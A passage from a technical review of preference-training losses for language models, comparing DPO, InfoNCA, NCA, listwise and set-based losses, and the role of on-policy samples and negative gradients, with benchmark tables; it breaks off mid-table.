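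With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the target for the sky response scored 9 is 3.4 times its original probability. The targets for the responses scored 7, 6 and 3 are 0.46, 0.17 and 0.008 times their original probabilities. The best response always has a label of at least $1/K$, so its target is never below its original probability.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that can give only four responses, whose rewards are 10, 3, 7 and 0. The training data contains a single pair, with the reward-10 response chosen and the reward-3 response rejected. The table lists three ways training could change the model. The losses follow from the two formulas with $\beta = 1$.

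| | Chosen (10) | Rejected (3) | Unseen (7) | Unseen (0) | Mean reward | DPO loss | NCA loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 5.85 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Outcome 1 | 20% | 10% | 5% | 65% | 2.65 | 0.34 | 1.39 |
| Outcome 2 | 20% | 10% | 65% | 5% | 6.85 | 0.34 | 1.39 |
| Outcome 3 | 60% | 30% | 5% | 5% | 7.25 | 0.34 | 1.20 |

The DPO loss falls by half in all three outcomes, even though the model ends up mostly giving the worst response in the first. The NCA loss improves only in the third, where the chosen response becomes more likely. In the other two, both training responses become less likely and unscored responses become more likely. This fall in the likelihood of chosen responses is called *likelihood displacement*. Chen and colleagues observed it in real training with DPO and InfoNCA, but not with NCA.

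A fixed target may also have a drawback. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) classes NCA as a pointwise method and DPO as a pairwise one, and notes that pairwise methods often gave the more robust signal in earlier ranking research.

### Raising the number of responses

For the main experiment, Chen and colleagues started with the Mistral-7B model that Tunstall and colleagues had fine-tuned for Zephyr, before the DPO stage. They trained a small set of added parameters for one epoch on UltraFeedback, then tested the model on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as the judge on both. Every training set included the best response to each prompt, and only the number of sub-optimal responses changed. The table multiplies MT-Bench scores by ten to match the scale of the AlpacaEval win rates.

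| Responses per prompt | InfoNCA, MT-Bench | InfoNCA, AlpacaEval | NCA, MT-Bench | NCA, AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.8 | 90.7 | 73.2 | 89.9 | 81.9 |
| 3 | 75.9 | 90.2 | 73.3 | 90.3 | 82.4 |
| 4 | 76.3 | 92.4 | 75.2 | 90.3 | 83.5 |

All four measures were higher with four responses than with two. The best response was the same throughout, so it cannot account for the difference. This counts against Claim A, that only the best response is useful.

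The gains are small and uneven, though. InfoNCA's AlpacaEval win rate dipped at $K=3$ before rising at $K=4$. NCA gained almost nothing on MT-Bench from the third response and nothing on AlpacaEval from the fourth. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 90% has a standard error of about one percentage point, and most of these figures come from a single training run. More reassuringly, Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with many settings of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and four responses consistently did better than two for both methods.

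Some of the benefit may come from extra training rather than from having several responses side by side. A run with $K=4$ processes twice as many responses per prompt as one with $K=2$. A control run with $K=2$ that went through the data twice, with a different sub-optimal response each time, would have separated the two explanations.

The extra responses add a modest amount to the gain from a single pair. On MT-Bench's scale of 1 to 10, the model started at 6.45, and ordinary DPO on Zephyr-style pairs raised it to 7.34. With all four responses, InfoNCA reached 7.63 and NCA 7.52, so DPO's gain was about three-quarters of InfoNCA's. InfoNCA with $K = 2$ is nearly the same method as DPO at the default $\alpha$, and it scored 7.38, so differences of a few hundredths are not meaningful here.

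InfoNCA and NCA also stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did, with KL divergences of 0.47 and 0.39 against DPO's 0.53, so their better scores did not come from moving further from it.

Both methods needed the reference policy in the loss. When Chen and colleagues defined $f$ by the trained policy's likelihood alone, without dividing by the reference policy's, InfoNCA's MT-Bench score fell to 4.65 and NCA's to 5.82, both below the score before preference training. The KL divergence rose to 4.39 and 3.32, respectively. Adding an SFT term brought the scores back to 7.15 and 6.88, still short of ordinary DPO. Sub-optimal responses can evidently do a lot of damage when the loss does not compare the trained model with the starting model.

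### Using every response with DPO

DPO can also use all four responses if developers turn them into several pairs. Chen and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first, DPO×3, pairs the best response with each of the other three. The second adds up the DPO losses for all six possible pairs.

At the start of training, each pair pushes its better response up by 0.5 and its worse one down by 0.5. Adding up the pairs for the sky prompt gives these totals:

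| Score | DPO×3 | DPO on all six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| 7 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

At the first step, DPO×3 weights the responses in the same proportions as InfoNCA with $\alpha$ near zero. The two diverge later, because InfoNCA pushes down hardest on whichever sub-optimal response has gained the most likelihood relative to the reference policy. DPO on all six pairs is different from the start, because it also pushes up the likelihood of the second-best response. The initial push is equally strong whether that response scored 8.9 or 4, as long as it beat two others.

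Chen and colleagues report that DPO on all six pairs did worse than ordinary DPO on one pair per prompt, while DPO×3 showed some benefit. They conclude that both multi-pair variants are inferior to InfoNCA and NCA, and attribute this to the lack of a proof that combining pairs leads to the ideal policy.

Human judgements do not support that conclusion for DPO×3. Raters compared responses to MT-Bench prompts, and the win rate against ordinary DPO was 58.1% for DPO×3 and 56.9% for InfoNCA. MT-Bench has 80 tasks with two rounds each, as *MPPO* (2024) describes, and the rating form required a verdict on each round. The percentages match 93 and 91 out of 160, so the methods probably differ by two judgements. With 160 judgements the standard error is about four percentage points, so these results give no basis for ranking DPO×3 and InfoNCA, and only weak evidence that either beats ordinary DPO.

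The similar win rates are unsurprising because the two methods are so alike at $\alpha = 0.01$. Chen and colleagues' theoretical explanation is also less convincing at that setting, because InfoNCA barely uses the scores that define the ideal policy.

A later comparison by another group found the opposite. In *Multi-Preference Optimization*, Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with several methods. They evaluated the models on MT-Bench and two newer tests: AlpacaEval 2, whose length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward longer answers, and Arena-Hard, which has 500 technical questions.

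| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO on one pair | 16.6 | 12.7 | 6.7 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO on all pairs | 14.9 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| Mistral-7B, InfoNCA | 14.8 | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO on one pair | 16.9 | 18.5 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO on all pairs | 16.3 | 13.7 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, InfoNCA | 15.9 | 14.8 | 7.6 |

InfoNCA beat single-pair DPO only on MT-Bench with Mistral-7B, one of the settings where Chen and colleagues had found an advantage. It did worse everywhere else, by several points on Arena-Hard. Gupta and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they may have spent less effort tuning InfoNCA. Even so, their results make it hard to claim that two more sub-optimal responses reliably improve a model. The results don't support Claim A either, because DPO on one pair already learns from a sub-optimal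 response.

### The same pairs with DPO and NCA

Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so Chen and colleagues also compared losses on pairs. With pairs, InfoNCA with near-zero $\alpha$ is the same as DPO, so NCA is the remaining alternative. They used UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, coding and logic problems. *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduced the dataset, which has about 86,000 prompts and 220,000 pairs.

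Each UltraInteract pair contains a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same step. Yuan and colleagues chose problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed to solve, sampled up to 20 attempts at a time, and switched to stronger models when none was correct. If that failed too, they gave the model the reference answer. They then continued from the incorrect attempt, adding error messages and a GPT-4 critique, and collected another pair each round, for up to five rounds. They checked attempts against known answers instead of scoring their quality, so the "best" response in a pair is the correct one.

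Chen and colleagues trained two models on these pairs together with UltraFeedback's 340,000. The averages cover eight reasoning tests.

| Model | Before | After DPO | After NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

About 86% of Mistral-7B's 11-point rise comes from two sets of simple arithmetic word problems, SVAMP and ASDiv. NCA raised SVAMP accuracy from 26.9% to 65.3%. The model had also never been trained on UltraInteract's correct solutions, so ordinary SFT on those might have produced much of the same gain.

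Mixtral-8×7B, a larger model, provides a better test of what the incorrect responses contribute, because Chen and colleagues first trained it on the correct ones with SFT. NCA then raised its overall score by only 1.6 points, while DPO lowered it by 6.2, with drops of 13 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and almost 19 on SVAMP. Both methods used the same training pairs, so whether the incorrect responses helped or hurt depended on the loss function.

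Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own models, which had also gone through SFT on correct solutions. Across 12 tests, their seven-billion-parameter model averaged 46.5 after SFT, 44.5 after DPO and 48.1 after NCA. A third method, KTO, which labels each response as good or bad instead of comparing pairs, reached 48.8. Their 70-billion-parameter model rose from 57.1 to 59.0 with NCA, but DPO training failed on that model. The two studies share authors and data, so neither independently confirms the other.

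Both groups suggest the same explanation. In general conversation a prompt has many acceptable answers, so a model that becomes less likely to give the chosen response may well give another good one instead. A mathematics problem has far fewer correct answers than incorrect ones, so probability lost by the correct solution more often goes to an incorrect one. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, $f$ for the correct responses fell below zero under DPO but stayed positive under NCA and KTO. The three methods also ranked in the same order by the final value of $f$ for these responses as by test score, although three methods are too few to establish a cause.

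Chen and colleagues therefore recommend NCA for mathematics and code, where good responses are rare and it helps to stay close to them. They suggest DPO for tasks such as summarising and role-playing, where there is no single right answer and the data records relative preferences.

### Measuring against the best response

None of these results tests Claim B, the ceiling claim. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks use prompts from outside the dataset and compare the trained models with each other or with a fixed opponent. The average could rise from 81.9 to 83.5 whether the models were well below the level of the best UltraFeedback responses or above it.

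The paper directly compares the trained models with the dataset's responses on only four sample prompts. For each prompt, it reports scores for the dataset's preferred response and for new responses from the models.

| Prompt | Preferred response in the dataset | NCA policy | DPO policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a question for a given answer | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Judge whether one statement implies another | 8 | 8 | 3 |
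| Count a word in a sentence | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Solve an equation | 9 | 9 | 7 |

The NCA policy outscored the preferred response once, matched it twice and fell short once. The one win is doubtful because the prompt supplied the statement that one gram equals 0.035 ounces, and the NCA policy's question also asked how many grams are in an ounce, which the statement does not directly give. On the second prompt, the NCA policy reproduced the preferred response word for word, including its stated confidence of 95%. Chen and colleagues included these samples to show that NCA keeps a model close to the preferred responses. That closeness protects the model from the errors in the DPO column, but it also limits how far the model can improve on the data.

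## Other ways to train on a ranked list

With the setting Chen and colleagues used, InfoNCA depends almost entirely on which response is best. Other losses use more information from the list, such as the order of the weaker responses or the size of the gaps between scores. They differ most in how they treat the middle responses, which are better than some and worse than others.

### Ranking as repeated choice

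The *Plackett–Luce model* extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best of all $K$ responses, then the best of those left, and so on. Let $f_i$ be the same quantity as in the InfoNCA loss, also called the *implicit reward* of response $i$. The probability of the ranking $y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{f_j}}.$$

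At the start of training, every implicit reward is zero, so the remaining responses are equally likely to be chosen at each step. For the four sky responses, the probability of the correct ranking is $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac1{24}$. The loss is minus the log of this probability, or 3.18.

Each choice pushes up the best remaining response and pushes down the others that remain. The response scored 7 gets −0.25 from the first choice and +0.67 from the second, for a total of +0.42. The totals for the responses scored 9, 6 and 3 are +0.75, −0.08 and −1.08. Only the order of the scores matters, so the second-best response would get the same push if its score were 8.9 or 6.1.

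Using this loss in place of the pairwise one gives the list form of DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues described but did not test. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a similar method called PRO. It replaces the implicit reward with the average log-likelihood per token, so it needs no reference policy, and it adds an SFT term on the top response. If the responses have scores, PRO can also multiply the log-likelihoods by the score gaps, so that a slightly worse response gets a milder penalty.

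PRO needed either the SFT term or the score gaps to stay stable. With three responses per prompt, one of them from the small open model Alpaca, the full method scored 58.72 on a separate reward model. It scored 59.71 without the SFT term, 58.40 without the score gaps, and 32.33 without either.

### Weighting pairs by how much they matter

Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, borrowed from search engines, which have long had to learn how to order a list of documents. They point out that the Plackett–Luce loss treats a list with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 exactly like one with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Their preferred loss, LiPO-λ, adds up the DPO losses for all pairs but gives each pair a weight:

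$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|.$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the response's quality label, between 0 and 1, and $\tau_i$ is its current position when the list is sorted by implicit reward. The first factor grows with the quality gap. For the top two responses in the example lists, it is about 58 times larger in the first list than in the second. The second factor is larger near the top of the list, and is about five times larger for a pair in positions 1 and 2 than for a pair in positions 3 and 4. Their product is the amount by which swapping the two responses would change a standard score for search results.

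### Good responses against bad ones

MPO (multi-preference optimisation), the method that Gupta and colleagues were promoting in their comparison with InfoNCA, divides the list in two. Responses that score above the prompt's average form the chosen set $C$, and the rest form the rejected set. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{i \in C} e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j}}.$$

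With one response in each set, MPO is the same as DPO. In the sky example, the average score is 6.25, so MPO puts the responses scored 9 and 7 in the chosen set and those scored 6 and 3 in the rejected set. It ignores order within each set. A weighted version, W-MPO, multiplies each response's term by $e^{\alpha_w d_i}$, where $d_i$ is the distance between the response's score and the average, so very good and very bad responses have more influence than middling ones.

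Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *REFA*, removed the reference policy, averaged the log-likelihood over the tokens, and added a term to stop the model from ending its answers too early. They also used the signed distance from the average, which is negative for rejected responses. They intended this to penalise the worst responses most, but the formula as written penalises them least, because a large negative distance shrinks their term in the loss and the push against them.

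Another weakness of MPO is that it can succeed by raising only one of the chosen responses. Suppose that partway through training, the response scored 7 accounts for 50% of the total $\sum_j e^{f_j}$ and the one scored 9 for 20%. MPO then pushes up the response scored 7 two and a half times as hard as the one scored 9.

Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, designed a loss for recommender systems that avoids this problem. A user may like several items without ranking them, and a Plackett–Luce loss would have to add up every possible order of the liked items, which for ten items means 3,628,800 orders. Mult-DPO instead uses

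$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mult-DPO}} = -\sum_{i \in C} f_i + |C| \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j},$$

where $|C|$ is the number of chosen items. In the same example, this loss pushes up the neglected 9 and leaves the 7 alone. A version with several preference levels applies the loss at each boundary between levels, and with one response per level it is identical to the Plackett–Luce loss.

### One chosen response against many rejected

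Self-Contrast needs no scores or rankings. In *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) used a model's SFT target as the chosen response, then sampled 32 or 64 responses from the model. They used a text-similarity model to discard the samples closest to the chosen response, since these might be just as good. They then ran DPO with up to 16 of the remaining samples as rejected responses.

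They argue that good answers to a prompt resemble one another while bad ones differ, so extra bad answers add more new information than extra good ones. They prove that many rejected responses can match the precision of several full preference pairs, up to a limit. If the training signal from rejected responses has three times the standard deviation of the signal from chosen ones, and the two are uncorrelated, four rejected responses match three pairs. Matching nine pairs takes 81 rejected responses, and no number of them can match more than ten pairs.

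Filtering for the responses least similar to the chosen one selects the most reliably bad responses, but many of them are irrelevant to the prompt and too easy to tell apart from the chosen one. On two general datasets, Liu, Song and colleagues kept the least similar 25%. They found that stricter filtering made the trained model worse, even though the labels were more accurate.

### How the first push differs

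The table shows the first push on each sky response. The overall size of the pushes depends on training settings, so each row is scaled to make its upward pushes add up to 1. The calculation assumes all four responses start tied. For LiPO-λ, it uses the scores divided by ten as labels and averages over the ways of breaking the initial tie in position. For W-MPO and REFA, it gives the distance from the average a weight of 1.

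| Loss | Uses | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random rejected response (average) | Best response | +1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Self-Contrast, if these three were the rejected samples | Chosen response | +1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| DPO on all six pairs | Order | +0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Plackett–Luce (list DPO; PRO without scores or SFT) | Order | +0.64 | +0.36 | −0.07 | −0.93 |
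| LiPO-λ | Order and scores | +0.82 | +0.18 | −0.12 | −0.88 |
| MPO, Mult-DPO | Two sets | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| W-MPO | Two sets and scores | +0.88 | +0.12 | −0.05 | −0.95 |
| REFA | Two sets and scores | +0.88 | +0.12 | −0.95 | −0.05 |

Scoring errors do the most harm in the middle columns, because graders find it hard to separate responses of similar quality. If the grader had swapped the middle two scores, giving the jargon-heavy response a 6 and the digressive one a 7, the push on the jargon-heavy response would go from +0.50 to −0.50 under MPO and from +0.36 to −0.07 under Plackett–Luce. It would change less under W-MPO, from +0.12 to −0.05, and would not change under single-pair DPO.

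Another problem is that all these losses compare responses only within a prompt. MPO treats four responses scored 9, 8, 8 and 7 the same as four scored 4, 3, 3 and 2, so it pushes down a response scored 8 on one prompt and pushes up a response scored 4 on another. Using the score gaps does not fix this, since the gaps are the same in both lists, and it also gives more weight to prompts on which the grader happened to spread its scores widely.

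### Comparisons with pairwise DPO

The table lists the most informative early comparisons. HH-RLHF is a set of dialogues from Anthropic in which people chose the better of two responses, and Reddit TL;DR is a set of forum posts to summarise. Nectar has seven ranked responses per prompt.

| Loss | Model | Data | Responses per prompt | Measure | DPO | List loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO | LLaMA-7B | HH-RLHF plus an Alpaca response | 3 | Reward score | 59.27 | 58.72 |
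| PRO | LLaMA-7B | HH-RLHF plus a ChatGPT response | 3 | Reward score | 64.10 | 67.97 |
| List DPO | T5-large | Reddit TL;DR | 8 | Win rate, % | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| List DPO | T5-large | HH-RLHF, helpful part | 8 | Win rate, % | 44.8 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | T5-large | Reddit TL;DR | 8 | Win rate, % | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| LiPO-λ | T5-large | HH-RLHF, helpful part | 8 | Win rate, % | 44.8 | 47.9 |
| MPO | Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 4 | AlpacaEval 2, % | 16.6 | 18.4 |
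| W-MPO | Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 4 | AlpacaEval 2, % | 16.6 | 20.3 |
| Self-Contrast | Mistral-7B | Nectar prompts | 1 chosen, 16 rejected | MT-Bench | 7.22 | 7.41 |

The T5 experiments are the best controlled, because Liu, Qin and colleagues trained every method on the same lists of eight responses and gave DPO all the pairs from each list. The list form of DPO did no better than DPO on pairs, although in theory fitting a whole ranking at once needs less data than splitting it into pairs. LiPO-λ did better, clearly on dialogue but only within the margin of error on summaries. Human raters also picked its summaries as the best of three 40% of the time, against 19% for DPO and 16% for list DPO. Its lead on dialogue shrank from 3.1 points to 1.0 when the policy had 11 billion parameters instead of 770 million.

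PRO's larger win came when the data included ChatGPT's responses, and much of the improvement came from having a better response to copy. Adding these responses raised DPO's score by 11 points and PRO's by 13, and plain SFT on the top response reached 63.83, almost level with DPO. Song and colleagues also tested PRO with only the part of its loss that favors the top response over the rest. The score fell only from 67.97 to 67.75 with ChatGPT's responses, and from 58.72 to 58.11 with Alpaca's. The order below the top response therefore added very little, though with three responses this test removed only one comparison.

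Weaker responses could still add useful variety. In lists of four, adding one response from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker model, worked better than adding two from Alpaca. This counts against Claim A.

Gupta and colleagues report larger gains for MPO with freshly sampled responses than on UltraFeedback, but the UltraFeedback comparison is more reliable because the DPO scores for the fresh responses came from another paper. W-MPO led DPO by a substantial 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, but scored 12.8 against DPO's 12.7 on Arena-Hard. A variant that compares one chosen response with all the others scored 15.2 on AlpacaEval 2, below single-pair DPO. REFA scored 21.6 on the same test, against 20.0 for SimPO, a pairwise method with no reference policy. REFA changed several things at once, so this comparison does not show how much the longer list helped.

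In the Nectar experiment, DPO and Self-Contrast used the same prompts and chosen responses. The model scored 6.78 before training, 7.28 after training with one self-generated rejected response, 7.39 with eight and 7.41 with sixteen. The first rejected response therefore provided about four-fifths of the total gain.

Two of these studies also compared the trained policy's responses with the chosen responses in the dataset. On HH-RLHF, a reward model scored the Self-Contrast policy's response higher than the chosen one 85% of the time, compared with 40% for the SFT policy. PRO, trained on the original HH-RLHF pairs, beat the chosen responses in 55% of GPT-4's judgements and lost in 41%. Human raters found PRO's responses about as good as the chosen ones, with 22.5% wins, 21.25% losses and the rest ties. The reward model scores are evidence against the ceiling claim, but the human result is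 much less favourable, and the chosen response in HH-RLHF was only the better of two.

### Rankings with more than one criterion

Researchers have more recently questioned whether a list has a single correct order, because UltraFeedback's ratings for separate qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty, can conflict. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces λ-DPO, which turns the ratings for each quality into a separate set of target probabilities over the list, then trains on a weighted mixture of them. The loss has the same form as InfoNCA's, and the weights vary during training. λ-DPO is unrelated to LiPO-λ.

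| Model | DPO | λ-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.69 | 46.23 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 36.84 | 39.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.44 | 63.26 |
| Qwen2 7B | 60.52 | 61.49 |

These are average accuracies on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, so they are weak evidence of the quality of open-ended answers. The gains were also uneven. Llama 3 8B improved by almost 13 points on a test of pronoun resolution but lost half a point on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Mixing the criteria may not be the main cause of the gains. In a further test, evidently on the smallest Llama model, training on helpfulness alone gave an average of 45.63, about three-quarters of the way from DPO's score to the full method's.

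*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) introduces POLPO, a method that ranks responses without combining the criteria. POLPO ranks one response above another only if the first passes every check that the second passes and at least one more. It then maximises the total Plackett–Luce probability of all the complete rankings that fit these comparisons.

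Suppose the checks for the sky prompt are correct physics, plain words and staying on topic, and each sub-optimal response fails a different one. The best response ranks above the other three, which have no order among themselves. Six of the 24 complete rankings fit this partial order, so their total probability at the start of training is 1/4. POLPO then pushes the three sub-optimal responses down equally, and the loss does not depend on whether jargon is worse than a digression.

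Yamashita and colleagues tested this on a small program-writing task with 60 checks, using a simple policy rather than a language model. POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program in all 15 runs, after an average of about 100,000 sampled programs. Two runs failed when the same loss was used with programs ranked by the number of checks passed. Group-based reinforcement learning with that number as its reward reached the 90% level in seven runs, even with 512,000 sampled programs. In one setting, the programs it produced passed 98% of checks on average but almost never passed one particular check. Language models trained on two coding benchmarks also produced more fully correct programs with POLPO than with the reward-based methods.

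Mult-DPO gives the clearest recent evidence that finer levels of preference can help, though for recommendations rather than chat. Zhu, Steck and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters on film ratings and scored how highly it ranked the films users liked, from 0 to 1. Using four preference levels instead of two raised the score from 0.065 to 0.073. But with two levels, Mult-DPO did no better on this dataset than a method based on SFT, which scored 0.066.

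### The cost of longer lists

The loss itself takes little computation. POLPO's loss added less than 0.1% to training time in the coding experiments. Most of the extra computation goes into generating, scoring and processing the additional responses. LiPO compared every pair of responses to produce its labels, so a list of eight needed 28 comparisons.

The amount of computation also depends on the length of the responses. A model can process a prompt once for all its responses, and Zhu, Steck and colleagues estimate that the attention computation for $c$ responses is proportional to $N_x^2 + cN_xN_i + cN_i^2$, where $N_x$ and $N_i$ are the numbers of tokens in the prompt and in each response. With a 1,000-token viewing history and 10-token film titles, going from two titles to four adds about 2% to this computation. With a 50-token question and 500-token answers, going from two answers to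 four almost doubles it.

A fair test therefore has to give pairwise DPO the same resources. Gupta and colleagues did this in two ways with Mistral-7B. In the first test, both methods had the same training time, and MPO beat DPO at every point. In the second, both trained on the same number of responses, and MPO with four responses to each of a quarter of the prompts beat DPO with two responses to each of half the prompts. This suggests that MPO's advantage does not come only from training on more text, but it does not separate the effect of the set-based loss from the effect of having more responses per prompt.

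Liu, Song and colleagues found that adding self-generated rejected responses did about as well on MT-Bench as training DPO on three times as many labelled preference pairs. It took more added responses than added pairs to get the same gain, but the responses required no new labels.

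## Copying good responses or pushing down bad ones: the comparison by Tajwar and colleagues

Nearly all the losses for ranked lists push down the probability of the worst response. Tajwar and colleagues tested how much this contributes, and when training a model to copy good responses is enough on its own.

Besides on-policy sampling and the negative gradient, Tajwar and colleagues tracked *sample reuse*, which means making several updates on each newly sampled response. PPO has all three features. REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method, makes only one update per sample. Both methods have a negative gradient, even though no one labels a response as rejected, because they subtract the average reward from each response's reward. A below-average response therefore gets a negative weight and becomes less likely.

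The methods that only copy responses were SFT on chosen responses, best-of-N, and *reward-weighted regression* (RWR), which copies every response but gives exponentially more weight to those with higher rewards. Tajwar and colleagues also tested DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected likelihoods instead of continually widening it.

### Bandit problems

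In a bandit problem, an agent takes one action and receives a reward. Here the action was a sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the reward was the average over the ten tokens of

$$R_1(a) = \exp\!\left(-\Big(\frac{a-70}{10}\Big)^2\right).$$

Token 70 has the maximum reward of 1, and tokens more than 20 places away have almost none. A second reward function, $R_2$, has the same shape but peaks at token 20. The reference policy gives token 20 about eight times the probability of token 70, so over ten tokens, the best response under $R_2$ is about a billion times as likely as the best under $R_1$.

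Tajwar and colleagues sampled ten responses per prompt from the reference policy and trained on this fixed set. Copying the best response did worse than IPO on both reward functions. They then added a term to the best-of-N loss that pushes down the other nine:

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}|x) + \beta \sum_{y_j \neq y_{\text{best}}} \log \pi_\theta(y_j|x).$$

Adding the extra term clearly beat plain best-of-N on both functions and closed most of the gap to IPO. Both versions copied the same best responses, so the improvement came from the nine sub-optimal ones. This is unusually clean evidence against Claim A. The extra term can keep falling without limit as a response's probability approaches zero, so Tajwar and colleagues stopped applying it once the probability was below a threshold.

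The bandit results also contradict the ceiling claim. With $R_1$, IPO on fixed data reached an average reward of 0.82. The definitions of the reward and the reference policy imply that the best of ten sampled responses would average only about 0.15. The policy could exceed its data by this much because each token adds to the reward separately. A response with two tokens near 70 usually beats a response with one, so the policy can learn from the comparisons which tokens are good and use them in all ten positions. The quality of an explanation of why the sky is blue does not add up word by word, so such a large improvement over the data is much less likely in ordinary language tasks.

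### Controlling the length of responses

The next experiments used language models, with rewards that depended only on response length. *Min Length* rewarded short responses, with an ideal length of zero, which the reference policy was unlikely to produce. *Mode Length* rewarded responses close to the dataset's average length of 203, which the reference policy already produced often. *Skew Length* also rewarded short responses, but Tajwar and colleagues cut 95% of the responses in the dataset to random, mostly short lengths, so that the data overlapped little with the reference policy.

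DPO did much better than running SFT on the chosen responses in Min Length and Skew Length. In Mode Length, all the methods did about equally well. The table gives final results for the methods that sampled new responses or had a negative gradient. Higher is better for the bandit reward, and lower is better for the two lengths.

| Method | New samples | Negative gradient | Bandit reward, $R_1$ | Min Length | Skew Length |
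|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO or DPO, fixed data | No | Yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| RWR | Yes | No | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
| PPO | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| IPO or DPO, new samples | Yes | Yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

In Min Length, DPO on fixed data almost reached the ideal length, while RWR remained far from it even though it sampled new responses throughout. In Skew Length, DPO on fixed data stalled at 11.8, and adding new samples brought this to zero. New samples and the negative gradient therefore complement each other, because new samples expose the model to more of the possible responses and the negative gradient lets it learn more from each batch. DPO with new samples converged in 0.4 hours on both length tasks, compared with 15.5 hours for RWR. The results for PPO and RWR varied widely, so small differences between them mean little.

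New samples helped even without new preference labels, because a reward model trained on the original preference data scored them. Reusing samples mattered less. In Min Length, two updates per sample improved best-of-N, but many more made it worse, because copying old samples keeps the policy close to its earlier versions. PPO still worked with eight updates per sample, since it excludes samples that have become too different from what the current policy produces.

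### AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback

For a more realistic test, Tajwar and colleagues used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences. A 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote two responses to each prompt, and a "gold" reward model chose the better one. They also trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. On both datasets, DPO improved the reward much more than SFT on the chosen responses did.

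This agrees with what Tunstall and colleagues found with Zephyr. It again counts against Claim A but does not test the ceiling claim.

The advantage of on-policy data depends on the model. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* reports that it was three times as effective as fixed data for Llama-3 but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr. According to the paper, this is because a model first needs diverse data to learn what people prefer, and only later benefits more from high-quality data.

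### Mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives

A *mode* is a peak in a probability distribution, here a response that a policy gives often. Let $q$ be the ideal policy and $p$ the current one. The two ways to measure the KL divergence between them penalise different mistakes.

The forward divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(q\|p)$, averages over the ideal policy's responses. It becomes large if $p$ gives very little probability to any of them, so minimising it is *mode-covering*, which means it pushes the policy to spread its probability over every good response. The reverse divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(p\|q)$, averages over the current policy's responses. It becomes large if $p$ often gives responses that $q$ would rarely give, but increases only slightly if $p$ leaves out one of several good responses. Minimising it is *mode-seeking*, because the policy can concentrate its probability on a few good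 responses.

Copying from a fixed dataset minimises a forward divergence, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the reverse one. If training can adjust each response separately, one step of size $\eta$ changes a response's log-probability by

$$\text{forward: } \eta\,(q - p), \qquad \text{reverse: } \eta\, p\left[\log\frac{q}{p} + D_{\text{KL}}(p\|q)\right],$$

plus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that a model usually gives a false explanation of the blue sky but sometimes gives one of two equally good ones. With $\eta = 1$, a single step has these effects:

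| Response | Ideal policy | Before | After a forward step | After a reverse step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False explanation | 2% | 70% | 47% | 32% |
| Good explanation, fairly common | 49% | 25% | 42% | 61% |
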